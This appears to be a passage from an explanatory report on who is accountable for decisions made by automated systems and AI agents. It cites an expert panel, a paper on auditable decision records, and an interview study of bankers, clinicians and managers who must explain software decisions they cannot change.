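A protocol can escalate a dispute to a person only if someone has been appointed to handle it. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted a panel of 29 experts in September 2026, and 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision and also holding the developers and the deploying company responsible.

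The panel's answers are opinions about what companies should do. They don't show how many pipelines have a named owner. A survey could measure this by sampling pipelines and asking who owns each one, whether that person can see its records and whether they can stop it. The survey should also ask who settles conflicts between agents, because a company could name an owner for every agent without making anyone responsible for settling those conflicts.

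An owner also needs enough information to explain what happened. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies six kinds of record for this purpose, covering matters such as a decision's context, logic and any human override. By this analysis, a system of fixed rules can supply five of the six by design, while a team of agents that delegate to each other cannot fully supply any. The comparison is theoretical and still needs testing on real failures.

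### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Some employees already have to answer for automated decisions that they cannot change. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used automated systems at work for at least three months. In interviews of about 90 minutes at their workplaces, they described their routine, demonstrated the system and discussed what they would change.

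| Field | People interviewed | Role of the software | Worker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 6 | Suggests diagnoses or flags problems | Makes the final decision |
| Finance | 5 | Approves or refuses loans | Explains the decision to the customer |
| Management | 5 | Assigns work or recommends a choice | Follows it or has to justify doing otherwise |

Lee and colleagues call the loan software an "arbiter" because it makes the decision, although it does not settle conflicts between other systems. They call the bank workers "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers who are refused ask the person in front of them why, not the system.

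The bankers often could not explain the software's decisions. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could only apologise. Others thought the software had missed important context when a bankruptcy followed a medical problem or natural disaster, but they had few ways to add that context or change the result.

This resembles the moral crumple zone, but without an accident. Lee and colleagues call it an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker must still answer for a decision the software now makes. The bankers wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. The EU's top court suggested a similar explanation in the refused phone contract case, and it would help the employee as well as the customer.

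In management, the software's recommendation usually took precedence unless someone argued against it. A recruiting director said people who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. But people did not always comply. A restaurant worker said the crew followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. Pilots near Boston also did not always follow a clear precedence rule.

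The study can't show how common these problems are. Each role came almost entirely from one field, so the bankers' difficulties may have more to do with lending than with the software's authority. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the managers who chose the systems. The interviews are also older than the publication date suggests. The same researchers published the design exercise from those sessions in *The AI-DEC* (2024), so the interviews describe loan and scheduling software from 2024 or earlier, not the AI agents of 2026.

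A separate field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found a similar pattern over several years, according to SmarterArticles. Employers expected workers to defend decisions the AI had made. Having to explain these decisions tended to push workers towards accepting the AI's verdict if the conversations no longer taught them anything.
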